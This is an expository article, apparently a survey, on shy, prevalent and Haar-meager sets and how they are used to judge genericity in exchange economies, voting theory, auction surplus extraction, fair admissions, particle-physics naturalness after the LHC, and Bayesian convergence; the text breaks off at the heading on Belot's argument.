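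Part of the theorem still holds. Elekes and Nagy report that if t ranges over a finite-dimensional space, a Borel set of pairs (f, t) is shy exactly when, for almost every f, the values of t paired with f form a null set. In this setting, we should therefore fix the function f first and let the environment t vary.

### Haar-meager sets

The definition of meager sets still works in infinite dimensions, but in 2013 Udayan Darji proposed a closer topological counterpart of shy sets. A Borel set S is Haar meager if there is a continuous map from some non-empty compact metric space K into the function space such that, for every function v, the points of K that the map sends into S + v form a meager subset of K. Here K replaces the test distribution. As with shy sets, any subset of a Haar meager Borel set is also Haar meager.

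Elekes and Nagy show that countable unions of Haar-meager sets are Haar meager and that every Haar-meager set is meager. In Rⁿ, every meager set is also Haar meager. That is not true in infinite-dimensional separable Banach spaces, where the set of sequences with no negative terms is a counterexample. The set is nowhere dense, and therefore meager, but it contains a shifted copy of every compact set. It is not Haar meager because, for any compact K and any continuous map from K into the space, some shifted copy of the set contains the whole image of K.

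Fubini's theorem fails for both notions in another of their examples, the set of pairs (s, t) of sequences of whole numbers with 0 ≤ sₙ ≤ tₙ for every n. For each t, there are only finitely many choices for each sₙ, so the possible sequences s form a compact set, which in this space is both shy and Haar meager. But the set of all such pairs contains a shifted copy of every compact set of pairs, so it is neither shy nor Haar meager.

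A Haar-meager set can have probability 1, just as a shy set can. In an infinite-dimensional Banach space, every compact set is Haar meager, because some line segment meets each shifted copy of the set in at most one point. The countable union of compact sets that has probability 1 under a given distribution is therefore Haar meager as well as shy.

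## 1970 to 2001 and after: generic economies and generic utilities

Results about economic models often fail for a few special values of the models' parameters, and economists use genericity theorems to justify ignoring those values. They first did this for models with finitely many parameters, where they could measure the set of exceptions by its ordinary volume. Later they let people's utility functions vary as well, which ruled out ordinary volume, so they had to choose between category and prevalence.

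### Exchange economies with too many equilibria

In an exchange economy, people trade goods but don't produce any. Each person starts with an endowment, which is a fixed amount of each good, and takes prices as given. A person's wealth is the value of their endowment at those prices. A person's demand function gives the amount of each good they want to consume at each combination of prices and wealth. Prices are in equilibrium if total demand for each good equals its total endowment. Only relative prices matter, so we can set the price of one good to 1.

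Suppose Ann and Ben always want to eat bread and cheese in equal amounts. Ann starts with 1 kg of bread and Ben with 1 kg of cheese. If bread costs 1 per kg and cheese costs p, Ann can afford 1/(1 + p) kg of each and Ben p/(1 + p) kg of each. These amounts add up to 1 kg of each food whatever p is, so every positive price is an equilibrium. The model predicts neither the price nor who gets most of the food. It also can't predict the effect of a small change, such as a new tax, because there are infinitely many equilibria near the old one.

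This depends on the totals being exactly equal. If Ann starts with 1.01 kg of bread, no positive price clears both markets, because Ann and Ben together always want as much bread as cheese. In the only remaining equilibrium, bread is free and some is left over.

### Debreu's theorem

Gérard Debreu proved in *Economies with a Finite Set of Equilibria* (1970) that such cases are exceptional. He fixed the demand functions of n people for m goods and let only the endowments vary, so an economy is a list of nm positive numbers. He assumed that the demand functions have continuous derivatives, that people spend all their wealth, and that at least one person's demand grows without limit as any price falls to zero while that person's wealth stays positive.

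The proof works backwards from prices to endowments. It starts with a choice of prices, Ann's wealth, and everyone else's endowments. These determine what everyone wants to consume, and therefore the endowment Ann must have for the markets to clear, which is total demand minus everyone else's endowments. The map F takes these choices to the resulting list of all endowments. Its inputs are m − 1 relative prices, one number for Ann's wealth, and m(n − 1) numbers for the other endowments. That makes nm numbers, as many as in the output. The equilibria of an economy correspond exactly to the inputs that F sends to it.

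By Sard's theorem, the critical values of F form a null set. One continuous derivative is enough because the inputs and outputs have the same dimension. The assumption about Ann's demand keeps equilibrium prices away from zero, which makes the set of critical economies closed as well as null, and therefore nowhere dense. If an economy is not critical, F has a smooth inverse near each input that it maps to that economy, so each equilibrium is isolated and moves smoothly when endowments change a little. Since the equilibria are isolated and form a compact set, there are finitely many of them.

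For a two-good example, let Ann start with 20 kg of bread and b kg of cheese, and Ben with c kg of bread and 20 kg of cheese. At a cheese price of p, Ann consumes 7/∛p kg of cheese and Ben consumes 7∛p kg of bread, and each spends the rest on the other food. If we write t for ∛p, the bread market clears when

bt³ − 7t² + 7t − c = 0.

If b and c are both 2, the solutions are t = 1/2, 1 and 2, so the equilibrium prices are 1/8, 1 and 8. As Ann's cheese, b, increases while c stays at 2, the two higher prices move towards each other, merge at about 2.6 when b reaches about 2.158, and then disappear, leaving one equilibrium price of about 0.12. The critical economies are those where the cubic has a repeated root. The discriminant, a polynomial in b and c, is zero at all of them, so they lie on a curve that is null and nowhere dense in the plane.

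By Debreu's theorem, the number of equilibria is generically finite, but uniqueness is not generic in either sense. If c is 2 and b is uniform between 2 and 3, the probability of three equilibria is about 16%. A regular economy can also be so close to a critical one that a tiny change in endowments makes the price drop from about 2.6 to 0.12.

### Plott's condition

According to Greinecker's *Generic Core-Emptiness in Spatial Models of Voting* (2009), Debreu's theorem allowed economists to say that a randomly chosen economy has finitely many equilibria with probability one. But voting theorists wanted to vary utility functions, and there is no Lebesgue measure on the space of those functions, so they needed a different notion of "almost all".

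In 1967 Charles Plott studied majority voting by an odd number of people, each with a smooth utility function, on policies represented by points in n-dimensional space. He showed that some majority will prefer another policy unless the current one satisfies a very demanding condition. It must be one voter's favourite, and the other voters must form pairs whose members want to move it in exactly opposite directions.

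With three voters, this condition amounts to 2n − 1 equations. Setting the slope of one voter's utility to zero in every direction takes n equations, and making the other two voters' directions of improvement opposite takes another n − 1. The policy has only n coordinates, which are the unknowns. In one dimension, we have one equation in one unknown, and the middle voter's favourite policy can be stable. In two or more dimensions, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so we expect no stable policy in a typical case.

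If each voter wants the policy to be as close as possible to a favourite point, finitely many numbers describe all the voters. With three voters in the plane, a stable policy exists only if the three favourite points lie on a line, a polynomial condition that almost never holds. Richard McKelvey showed that when no stable policy exists in this model, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

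For general smooth utility functions, voting theorists turned to category. Their first results were wrong. Jeffrey Banks found a mistake in a proof by McKelvey and Norman Schofield, and in 1995 proved a corrected theorem. Suppose a change of policy needs the support of q out of N voters. If

n > (N − q + 1)(q − 1)/(N − q),

there is no stable policy for an open dense set of lists of utility functions. With 101 voters and majority rule, this requires at least 52 dimensions. Donald Saari later reduced the requirement to n > 2q − N, which is only two dimensions in this case, for a comeager set of lists. Saari also showed that with fewer dimensions, a stable policy exists throughout some open set of lists.

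Greinecker objects to the Whitney topology, which these theorems use. In it, a sequence of functions converges only if all but finitely many of them equal the limit outside some bounded region. For example, the functions x/k don't converge to zero as k grows. The topology Ariel Rubinstein used for a similar theorem about preferences has a worse defect, because every sequence of preferences converges in it to complete indifference. Any non-empty set of preferences therefore counts as coming arbitrarily close to indifference.

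Saari called the exceptions to a comeager property "improbable, carefully concocted examples", but they need not be improbable, since the Liouville numbers are comeager and have measure zero. For the voting problem, however, a probabilistic version is available. The proof of Banks's theorem uses René Thom's transversality theorem, which makes counts of equations and unknowns rigorous. Greinecker replaces Thom's theorem with a version for prevalence, proved earlier by Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, and shows that under Banks's condition almost every list of smooth utility functions has no stable policy.

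### Prevalence relative to a convex set

Greinecker's theorem ranges over all smooth utility functions. Economists usually add assumptions, such as that people prefer more of a good to less. In *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, Anderson and Zame (2001) call the topological notions of genericity "less compelling" than full Lebesgue measure and would prefer to use prevalence. But they note that prevalence doesn't directly apply to most economic problems, because the relevant functions form only a small part of a vector space. Increasing utility functions, for example, are shy among the continuous functions.

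Stinchcombe (2002) explains in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics* that probability distributions have the same problem. The distributions on the natural numbers belong to the vector space of signed measures, which can have negative weights and any total. If we change only the weight on one number, the total equals 1 for at most one value of that weight. A line in that direction therefore meets every shifted copy of the set of distributions at most once, so the set is shy.

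In finite dimensions, we can avoid this by using a smaller surrounding space. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle that has no volume in R³ but has positive area in its own plane. In infinite dimensions this may not help. For distributions on the natural numbers, the corresponding space is the set of signed measures with total weight 1, and the distributions are shy there too. To show this, we divide the numbers from 2 onwards into blocks, with k³ numbers in the kth block, and move a weight of 1/k² from one randomly chosen number in each block to the number 1. Any signed measure has a weight of at least 1/k² on at most a constant times k² of the numbers, so the chance that the chosen number's weight stays non-negative is at most a constant divided by k. Since there are infinitely many independent choices, some weight becomes negative with probability one.

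Anderson and Zame instead test a set by making changes that stay inside the class of interest. Let C be a convex set, which means that it contains all mixtures of its members. A subset E is finitely shy in C if there is a finite-dimensional space H such that some shifted copy of C meets H in a set of positive volume, while every shifted copy of E meets H in a null set. (C must also be complete under some distance that gives the same topology, and E must be a Borel set or lie inside a suitable one.)

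For example, let C be the set of increasing continuous utility functions for amounts of money from 0 to 1, and let E be the set of those that are indifferent between receiving 1/2 for certain and a fair gamble between 0 and 1. Adding sx², where s is between 0 and 1, to any function in C gives another function in C. This raises the utility of the certain amount by s/4 and the expected utility of the gamble by s/2, so the two can be equal for at most one value of s. E is therefore finitely shy in C.

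A countable union of finitely shy sets may not be finitely shy, because each set may need different directions for its test. Anderson and Zame's more general definition solves this problem by allowing test distributions that are not finite-dimensional. For E to be shy, the definition requires test distributions arbitrarily close to every member c of C, concentrated on mixtures of c with other members of C that give c nearly all the weight. Each of these distributions must give probability zero to every shifted copy of E. Every finitely shy set is also shy in this sense.

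One of their applications extends Debreu's theorem. Most people own none of most goods, but endowments that contain zeros form a null set, so a result for almost all endowments may not cover any of them. Anderson and Zame prove that exchange economies are still generically regular when some people have to start with none of certain goods. Another application concerns games with a continuum of actions and smooth payoffs. Generically, such a game has only finitely many Nash equilibria in which no player randomizes. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their own action alone.)

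The result still depends on the choice of C. Stinchcombe considers a statistical method that works only if a population's mean equals its standard deviation. The pairs of positive numbers that meet this condition form a null set, but exponentially distributed waiting times always meet it. Someone who studies such waiting times would be wrong to reject the method just because it generically fails.

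### Can a seller extract the full surplus?

A dispute about auctions shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a seller offers one object to two bidders. Each values it at either $50 or $200, knows only their own value, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other's value is the same. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each bidder does best by bidding their true value. A bidder with the low value gains nothing. A bidder with the high value has a 20% chance of facing a low bid and gaining $150, so their expected gain is $30.

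The seller can capture this gain with an entry fee that depends on the other bidder's bid. Each bidder pays $40 if the other bids high and receives $10 if the other bids low. A low-value bidder expects to pay 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = $0, and a high-value bidder expects to pay 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = $30. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect the fee, so bidding truthfully is still best. The seller now receives the full surplus, which is the expected value of the object to the bidder who values it most.

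The scheme works because the two types of bidder have different beliefs. If the values were independent, both types would expect to pay the same fee, and a fee high enough to remove the high-value bidder's gain would drive the low-value bidder away. Zvika Neeman observed that full extraction requires a bidder's beliefs to reveal the bidder's value.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had shown in the 1980s that full extraction is generically possible when each bidder has a fixed, finite number of types. In the example with two types per bidder, beliefs fail to reveal values only if the four joint probabilities satisfy one polynomial equation.

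Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, reach the opposite conclusion for a larger space. A prior is a probability distribution over the bidders' types, where a type consists of a value and beliefs about the other bidders. Heifetz and Neeman consider convex families of priors. Their main example is the family of all common priors on the universal type space, which includes every hierarchy of beliefs about values, about others' beliefs, and so on. They prove that if a convex family contains at least one prior for which beliefs don't reveal values, then, under mild technical conditions, the priors that allow full extraction are finitely shy in that family.

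The proof mixes priors. Suppose a seller puts 99.9% probability on a prior in which beliefs reveal values and 0.1% on one in which they don't. The mixed prior doesn't allow full extraction, because two types with the same beliefs and different values still have positive probability. A straight line from the first prior to the second therefore immediately leaves the set of priors in which beliefs reveal values. More generally, a line in this direction meets every shifted copy of that set at most once, which is what finite shyness requires. Crémer and McLean's space excludes such mixtures, since mixing two priors with two types per bidder can give a prior with four. Barelli (2009) concludes in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* that the two results are not comparable.

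Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, also study priors on the universal type space but find that full extraction is topologically generic. Two priors are close in their weak* topology if they assign similar probabilities to similar types. The proof uses the facts that finite priors allowing full extraction are dense, and that a mechanism that extracts all but ε of the surplus from one prior does the same for all sufficiently close priors, as *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains. So for each ε, the set of priors that allow the seller to extract all but ε contains an open dense set. The priors that belong to all of these sets, for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, therefore form a comeager set.

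The two theorems are compatible. Chen and Xiong's theorem requires only that the seller come arbitrarily close to full extraction, and Heifetz and Neeman show that even this is impossible if the same beliefs can go with different values. Chen and Xiong's comeager set is therefore contained in Heifetz and Neeman's shy set.

Whether full surplus extraction is topologically generic also depends on the topology. In their *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"* (2013), Chen and Xiong consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors assign to the same event. Full extraction becomes impossible if any prior is mixed with a tiny probability of two bidder types that have the same beliefs but values of 1 and 1/2. In total variation, a small enough further change can't eliminate these types. In the weak* topology, a small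 change can give them slightly different beliefs, which makes full extraction possible again.

| Result | Priors considered | Sense of "generic" | Is full extraction generic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crémer and McLean | Fixed finite number of types | All except special cases in finite dimensions | Yes |
| Heifetz and Neeman | Convex family, such as all priors on the universal type space | Outside a finitely shy set | No |
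| Chen and Xiong | All priors on the universal type space | Comeager in the weak* topology | Yes |
| Chen and Xiong's supplement | All priors on the universal type space | Comeager in total variation | No |

None of these results measures how much money is at stake for the seller. In the mixture above, the seller can still extract everything in the 99.9% case, so the loss may be negligible even though full extraction is impossible. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that, for any small ε, the priors under which the seller can extract all but a share ε of the surplus are neither shy nor prevalent.

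Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Models with Large Type Spaces*, strengthen the topological result. They show that, for a given set of types, full extraction is possible for a set of functions from types to values and beliefs that is comeager in a wide range of topologies. They still agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in the real world. Their reason is that a seller would need to know very precisely how each bidder's beliefs depend on the bidder's type, which is unrelated to genericity.

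### Fair admissions and accurate rewards

Researchers outside economic theory now use relative prevalence too. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) apply it to rules for college admissions. One fairness condition they study, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among applicants who would not. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies this condition has an alternative that everyone who values both graduation and diversity would prefer, whatever weight they put on diversity.

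With two groups, a policy that is not worse in this way must set an admission threshold for each group, so it has two unknowns. The number of places gives one equation and the two parts of the fairness condition give two more, so there are more equations than unknowns, as with Plott's condition. Nilforoshan and colleagues make this rigorous by changing the distribution only among applicants who would not graduate. The first two equations still determine the same thresholds, but almost every such change violates the third.

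If there are only m possible combinations of characteristics and outcomes, "almost every" refers to ordinary volume on the (m − 1)-dimensional set of distributions. Relative prevalence extends this to infinitely many combinations. The theorem assumes that the benefit of admitting an applicant has a density, which excludes cases where many applicants are exactly tied. It also concerns exact fairness and doesn't give the size of the loss. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, some other definitions of fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores, and the loss was large.

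Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, ask whether the most accurate way to reward people for following a rule also maximizes compliance. People differ in how burdensome they find compliance. An authority sees only a noisy signal of each person's behaviour and announces in advance that it will reward everyone whose signal exceeds a threshold. To maximize compliance, it should set the threshold at the signal that someone who complied and someone who didn't are equally likely to produce. This threshold can also maximize accuracy only if exactly half of people comply. If 80% comply, a signal at this threshold probably comes from someone who complied, so a more lenient threshold is more accurate.

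Patty and Penn prove that the cost distributions for which exactly half comply are finitely shy in certain families. These families have finitely many parameters, so finite shyness means measure zero. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that a set of positive measure contains an interval when all but one of the parameters are fixed, which is false for a fat Cantor set. The result still holds, because they also assume that mixing two parameter values mixes the corresponding distributions. The share who comply is then a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and it equals one half only on a set of lower dimension.

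The two thresholds can still be almost the same. Suppose the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for people who comply and −1 for those who don't. The threshold that maximizes compliance is 0. If 51% comply at that threshold, the most accurate threshold is about −0.02, a difference that would rarely change who gets a reward.

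## From 1979: naturalness in particle physics as a test of prediction from genericity

Economists use genericity theorems to set aside exact coincidences, such as two equal endowments. Particle physicists have used a related argument to predict new particles. If a theory fits the data only when its parameters balance each other very precisely, they suspect it is incomplete and look for something that would make the balance unnecessary. They call a theory natural if it needs no such balance. Experiments have tested several of these predictions, most recently at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

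### The Higgs mass

The main example is the Higgs boson, a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. (Physicists measure both mass and energy in GeV, and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.) In quantum theory, short-lived "virtual" particles contribute to this mass. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, estimates that they change its square by

δm² = κΛ²,

where κ is about 0.03 and Λ is the highest energy at which the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, still holds. The observed squared mass is the sum of this correction and a "bare" term, which physicists can set to whatever value fits the data.

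The Standard Model leaves out gravity, so physicists expect it to fail by the Planck scale, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become important. If it holds up to that energy, the correction is 0.03 × (1.2 × 10¹⁹)², or about 4 × 10³⁶ GeV². The observed squared mass is 125², or about 16,000 GeV², so the bare term must cancel the correction to within about one part in 3 × 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide. If the correction is no larger than the observed squared mass, Λ is at most about 700 GeV, and new particles should appear around that energy.

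In a 1979 lecture, *Naturalness, chiral symmetry, and spontaneous chiral symmetry breaking* (1980), Gerard 't Hooft proposed a rule that he called a "dogma". As Hořava (2016) quotes it in *Surprises with Nonrelativistic Naturalness*, a parameter may be very small at a given energy only if setting it to zero would increase the symmetry of the system. The electron's mass meets this condition. If the electron had no mass, the quantum theory of electromagnetism would have an extra symmetry, so every correction to the mass is proportional to the mass itself, and a small mass stays small. The Standard Model has no symmetry that protects the Higgs mass in this way.

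### Measuring fine-tuning

't Hooft's rule doesn't specify how small is too small. Barbieri and Giudice (1988), in *Upper Bounds on Supersymmetric Particle Masses*, used a numerical standard to test supersymmetry, the most popular proposal for making the Higgs mass natural. In a supersymmetric theory every known particle has a partner, and the partners' contributions cancel most of the correction to the Higgs mass. The heavier the partners are, the more of the correction remains. Barbieri and Giudice treated the mass M of the Z boson, which is closely tied to the Higgs mass, as a function of the theory's parameters a₁, a₂ and so on. Their measure is

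Δ = max |(aᵢ/M²) ∂M²/∂aᵢ|,

which is roughly the percentage change in M² when the most influential parameter changes by 1%. They required Δ to be below 10 and derived upper limits on the partners' masses.

*Measures of Fine Tuning* (Anderson and Castaño, 1995) gives the formula m² = g²Λ₁² − Λ₂² for a particle of mass m. If g = 1, Λ₁ = 1,000 GeV and Λ₂² = 990,000 GeV², then m² is 10,000 GeV² and m is 100 GeV. The sensitivity of m² to g is 2g²Λ₁²/m², which is 200, so raising g by 0.1% raises m² by 20%, to about 12,000 GeV².

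With the other numbers fixed, the sensitivity is 200 or more exactly when m is between 0 and 100 GeV, which happens when g is between about 0.995 and 1. These values of g form an interval, which is neither meager nor comeager, and category has no finer degrees of size by which the interval could count as small. The single value of g that makes m exactly 100 GeV is null and nowhere dense, but so is the value that gives any other mass. An argument against fine-tuning therefore needs a measure or a standard like Δ, which isn't a probability.

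The probability of fine-tuning depends on the range of g, but Δ does not. If g is uniform between 0 and 2, it falls in the interval with probability 0.25%. If it is uniform between 0.99 and 1.01, the probability is 25%. Δ is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how we write the parameters. For example, the sensitivity of m² to g² is 100, half its sensitivity to g.

A large Δ also doesn't always indicate a coincidence. Anderson and Castaño point out that the proton's mass has a sensitivity of more than 100 to the strength of the strong nuclear force at the Planck scale. But no large terms cancel to produce this mass, and it would be just as sensitive if the mass had another value. They therefore divide the sensitivity by its average over the allowed parameters, which gives about 1 for the proton and a very large number for the Higgs. To compute the average, they must choose a range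 and a distribution for the parameters, and they acknowledge that this choice is partly arbitrary. Dimopoulos and Giudice (1995), in *Naturalness Constraints in Supersymmetric Theories with Non-Universal Soft Terms*, kept the original measure to avoid depending on the range.

### The charm quark and other early cases

The clearest success of naturalness concerns the charm quark. In the early 1970s physicists knew of three kinds of quark, and knew that two forms of the neutral kaon, a particle that contains a strange quark, differ in mass by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵. In a theory with three quarks, virtual particles contribute an amount proportional to Λ² to this difference. Giudice calculates that the contribution exceeds the measured difference if Λ is above about 2 GeV. If the three-quark theory had held up to 100 GeV, the contribution would have been about 2,500 times too large, and something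 else would have had to cancel almost all of it.

A fourth quark removes most of the contribution from energies above its own mass. Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had proposed such a quark in 1970, and Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the kaon masses to estimate its mass before its discovery in 1974. The charm quark turned out to have a mass of about 1.2 GeV. Gaillard and Lee used no probability distribution over parameters and assumed only that no unrelated term happened to cancel most of the one they calculated.

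Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, considers this the only prediction that physicists made from naturalness and later confirmed. Two other particles fit the pattern only in hindsight, because physicists found them before anyone described the problems they solve as naturalness problems. The positron keeps corrections to the electron's mass small, and the rho meson does the same for the difference in mass between charged and neutral pions.

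Other predictions failed. The energy density of empty space is so low that, by the same reasoning, current theories should break down at energies above 0.003 electronvolts, less than a hundredth of the energy of a photon of visible light, but they don't. Kenneth Wilson argued in 1970 that elementary particles without spin, such as the Higgs, were unlikely to exist at accessible energies, since nothing would protect their masses. In 2004, eight years before the Higgs was discovered, Wilson called this a blunder. Giudice also reports that if Δ was below 10, LEP2, an accelerator that preceded the LHC in the same tunnel, should have found supersymmetric particles, but it found none.

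### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the LHC started, Giudice calculated that new particles should exist below about 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) if the Higgs mass was natural, and wrote that the naturalness criterion would fail if the LHC found no new phenomena linked to that scale. On June 14, 2026, the LHC produced its last collisions before a four-year upgrade, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*. It had discovered the Higgs boson and more than 85 particles made of quarks, but not the physics beyond the Standard Model that many had expected (Lee 2026, *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting a Major Upgrade*).

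The LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have instead ruled out ranges of masses. Naturalness favours light partners for the top quark and for the gluon, which carries the strong force. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports that ATLAS excludes gluinos, the partners of gluons, up to 2.25 TeV and top squarks up to 1.23 TeV, at 95% confidence. In *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (November 2026), the CMS Collaboration excluded charginos, the partners of the W and charged Higgs bosons, up to 1.12 TeV and partners of the electron and muon up to 0.7 TeV. Many searches look for momentum carried off by an invisible particle, but some versions of supersymmetry produce no such particle. *Search for new physics using single-lepton events with high multiplicities of jets* (2026) doesn't require this missing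 momentum and still excludes gluinos up to 1.89 TeV. Other proposals for a natural Higgs mass use extra dimensions of space. For one of these, *Search for new particles decaying into top quark-antiquark pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2026) excludes heavy relatives of the gluon from 0.5 to 5.5 TeV.

These limits rest on simplifying assumptions. Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, explains that most searches use models with only a few new particles, which usually decay in a single way. The highest limits also tend to assume that the lightest partner has almost no mass. If the mass difference between the top squark and this partner is between the masses of the W boson and the top quark, the November search excludes the top squark only up to 500–540 GeV. That search used only about a quarter of the collisions the LHC has now delivered.

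We can roughly convert the limits into degrees of fine-tuning. Dimopoulos and Giudice found that gluinos and top squarks should be lighter than about 400 GeV if Δ is at most 10, and that these bounds grow approximately as the square root of Δ. A top squark heavier than 1.23 TeV therefore requires a Δ of at least about 95, and a gluino heavier than 2.25 TeV requires at least about 320. So supersymmetry no longer makes the Higgs mass natural by the original standard, at least in models like theirs.

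The coincidence that the LHC has revealed so far is far less extreme than one part in 3 × 10³², a figure that assumes nothing new appears up to energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the LHC's collisions. If the Standard Model holds up to 10 TeV, the correction to the squared Higgs mass is about 3 × 10⁶ GeV², and the bare term has to cancel it to within one part in 200. A one-in-200 coincidence is surprising, but physicists have examined many parameters, so a few such coincidences would not be strange.

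The record also doesn't establish a success rate for naturalness, because there are only a few cases, physicists noticed some of them in hindsight, and none is a random draw from a known set of possible laws. The failure at the LHC deserves more weight than most because physicists made the prediction beforehand. But the prediction assumed both naturalness and that the new particles would be of a kind the LHC could detect, so its failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

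Estimates of how much of supersymmetry remains also depend on the range of parameters. *pMSSM versus complete models and the excellent prospects for top-squark discovery* (2026) describes a scan over 19 parameters with very high upper limits. From this scan alone, one might conclude that the LHC has excluded only a tiny part of the possibilities and that supersymmetry is almost never natural. The paper describes the prospects for finding top squarks after the LHC upgrade as excellent.

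### Hossenfelder's objection

Hossenfelder argues that a number needs an explanation only if it is improbable, and that physicists who call the Higgs mass improbable have no probability distribution to support this. They usually assume, often without saying so, that a parameter without units has a probability distribution of width about 1, and conclude that its typical size is about 1. Someone who assumed a width of 10⁻¹⁴ would find that two parameters typically differ by about 10⁻¹⁴. Calling such a narrow distribution finely tuned would require a probability distribution over probability distributions, and so on without end. Bayesian methods only move the problem to the choice of a prior.

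In Hossenfelder's historical example, astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun because they could see no shift in the positions of the stars, and if the Earth did move, the stars would have had to be "unnaturally" far away. They had simply assumed that the stars should be about as far from the planets as the planets are from each other. Arguments of this kind work when we have statistics, as we do for solar systems, but we have observed only one set of laws of nature.

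*Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018) defends a position between refusing to estimate the probability of fine-tuning and assuming a uniform distribution. On this view, the probability density doesn't vary radically over a region much larger than the finely tuned one, so a small volume generally means a small probability. This is a stronger assumption than the one behind Werndl's typicality measures. A distribution with a density gives null sets probability zero, but it can still put most of the probability on a set of small positive volume.

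For a cutoff at the Planck scale, the assumption can be quite weak. Even if the density near exact cancellation were 10²⁰ times its average, the probability of the required cancellation would be less than one in a trillion. But the distribution could be even more concentrated, and the paper itself mentions physical mechanisms that can produce sharp peaks. *Evidence for the Multiverse in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2007) adds that redefining a parameter changes the form of its distribution. Hossenfelder's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats one part in 3 × 10³² as the probability of the observed Higgs mass. Nobody can sample the parameters of nature repeatedly to check how they vary, as experimenters can with the starting states of a gas.

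### Independence of scales

Some defenders of naturalness argue from effective field theory instead of probabilities. Effective field theory describes physics at low energies without requiring knowledge of the details at high energies. We can calculate the Moon's orbit, for example, without knowing what its electrons are doing. Under certain conditions, the decoupling theorem lets physicists leave heavy particles out of a low-energy theory, apart from small corrections and changed parameter values. The philosopher Porter Williams argues in *Two Notions of Naturalness* (2018) that such results justify some expectation that low-energy physics is insensitive to high-energy details. The Higgs mass violates this expectation, because a tiny change in the parameters at high energies would change it enormously.

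This argument needs no distribution, because it concerns how one quantity depends on another. It also changes how the LHC's results should be interpreted. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) reports that, on Williams's account, the absence of new particles empirically challenges a structural feature of quantum field theory. Giudice likewise wrote that if the LHC found nothing, the explanation of the Higgs mass would lie outside effective field theories.

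Hossenfelder accepts that the Higgs mass is sensitive in this way but denies that it matters. Electrons in the Moon can move, whereas the parameters of nature have fixed values, so sensitivity to a change in them is only a mathematical property of the theory. Effective field theory works whenever high-energy processes have little effect on low-energy ones, whether or not the theory is natural. The Standard Model makes accurate predictions despite its unnatural Higgs mass. Williams concedes part of this. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) quotes him as saying that unnatural theories seem to violate "the spirit, though not the letter" of how effective field theory relates different scales. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) also defends naturalness but agrees that effective field theory sets no limit on the size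 of the corrections.

The defenders are therefore extrapolating from cases in which low-energy physics did not depend on high-energy details. Their argument gives physicists a reason to look for new particles, but not a probability of finding them at a particular energy. Effective field theory also does not determine the right limit for Δ. Barbieri and Giudice set it at 10, and Anderson and Castaño report that others raised it to as much as 100. By Dimopoulos and Giudice's rule, gluinos can weigh up to about 0.4 TeV if the limit is 10, 1.3 TeV if it is 100, and 4 TeV if it is 1,000.

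## From 2013: the topological objection to Bayesian convergence theorems

Hossenfelder objects to naturalness because physicists have no probability distribution over the laws of nature, but Bayesian agents always have a distribution. A Bayesian agent's credences, or degrees of belief, obey the rules of probability. After learning some evidence, the agent replaces its credence in each claim with the claim's probability conditional on that evidence. The agent's starting credences are its prior. Belot argued in 2013 that these rules make Bayesians arrogant, because on some questions they must be certain of eventually reaching the truth even though they fail for a comeager set of possible data.

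### Lévy's upward theorem

Suppose an agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole sequence belongs to some Borel set H. Paul Lévy proved in 1937 that, with probability one, the agent's credence in H converges to 1 if the sequence belongs to H and to 0 if it doesn't. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando 2024) gives the general version, in which the agent estimates a numerical quantity, such as a physical constant.

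The proof relies on the fact that finitely many digits nearly determine any such H. For some N, there is a set F that depends only on the first N digits and differs from H with probability less than 0.0001. Let D be the set of sequences in exactly one of F and H, and consider the finite strings at which the agent's credence in D first reaches 1%. No such string extends another, so no sequence begins with more than one of them. For each string, D contains at least 1% of the probability of the sequences that begin with it. Since D has probability below 0.0001, these strings have a total probability below 0.01.

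So with probability above 99%, the agent's credence in D never reaches 1%. After N digits the agent knows whether the sequence is in F, and from then on their credence in H is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, whichever is correct, unless the sequence is in D. The credence therefore stays within 0.01 of the truth from some point on with probability above 98.9%. Replacing 0.0001 with smaller numbers brings this probability as close to 1 as we like, and the same argument works for margins narrower than 0.01.

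All these probabilities come from the agent's own prior. Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one third of the time is also certain of converging to the coin's true bias, but will converge to it only if the bias really is one third. Zaffora Blando describes the theorem as a result about what agents must believe, with no outside guarantee that they will succeed. Defenders of Bayesianism still value it because it means anyone who accepts the rules of probability cannot coherently doubt that they will learn from experience.

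### Belot's argument

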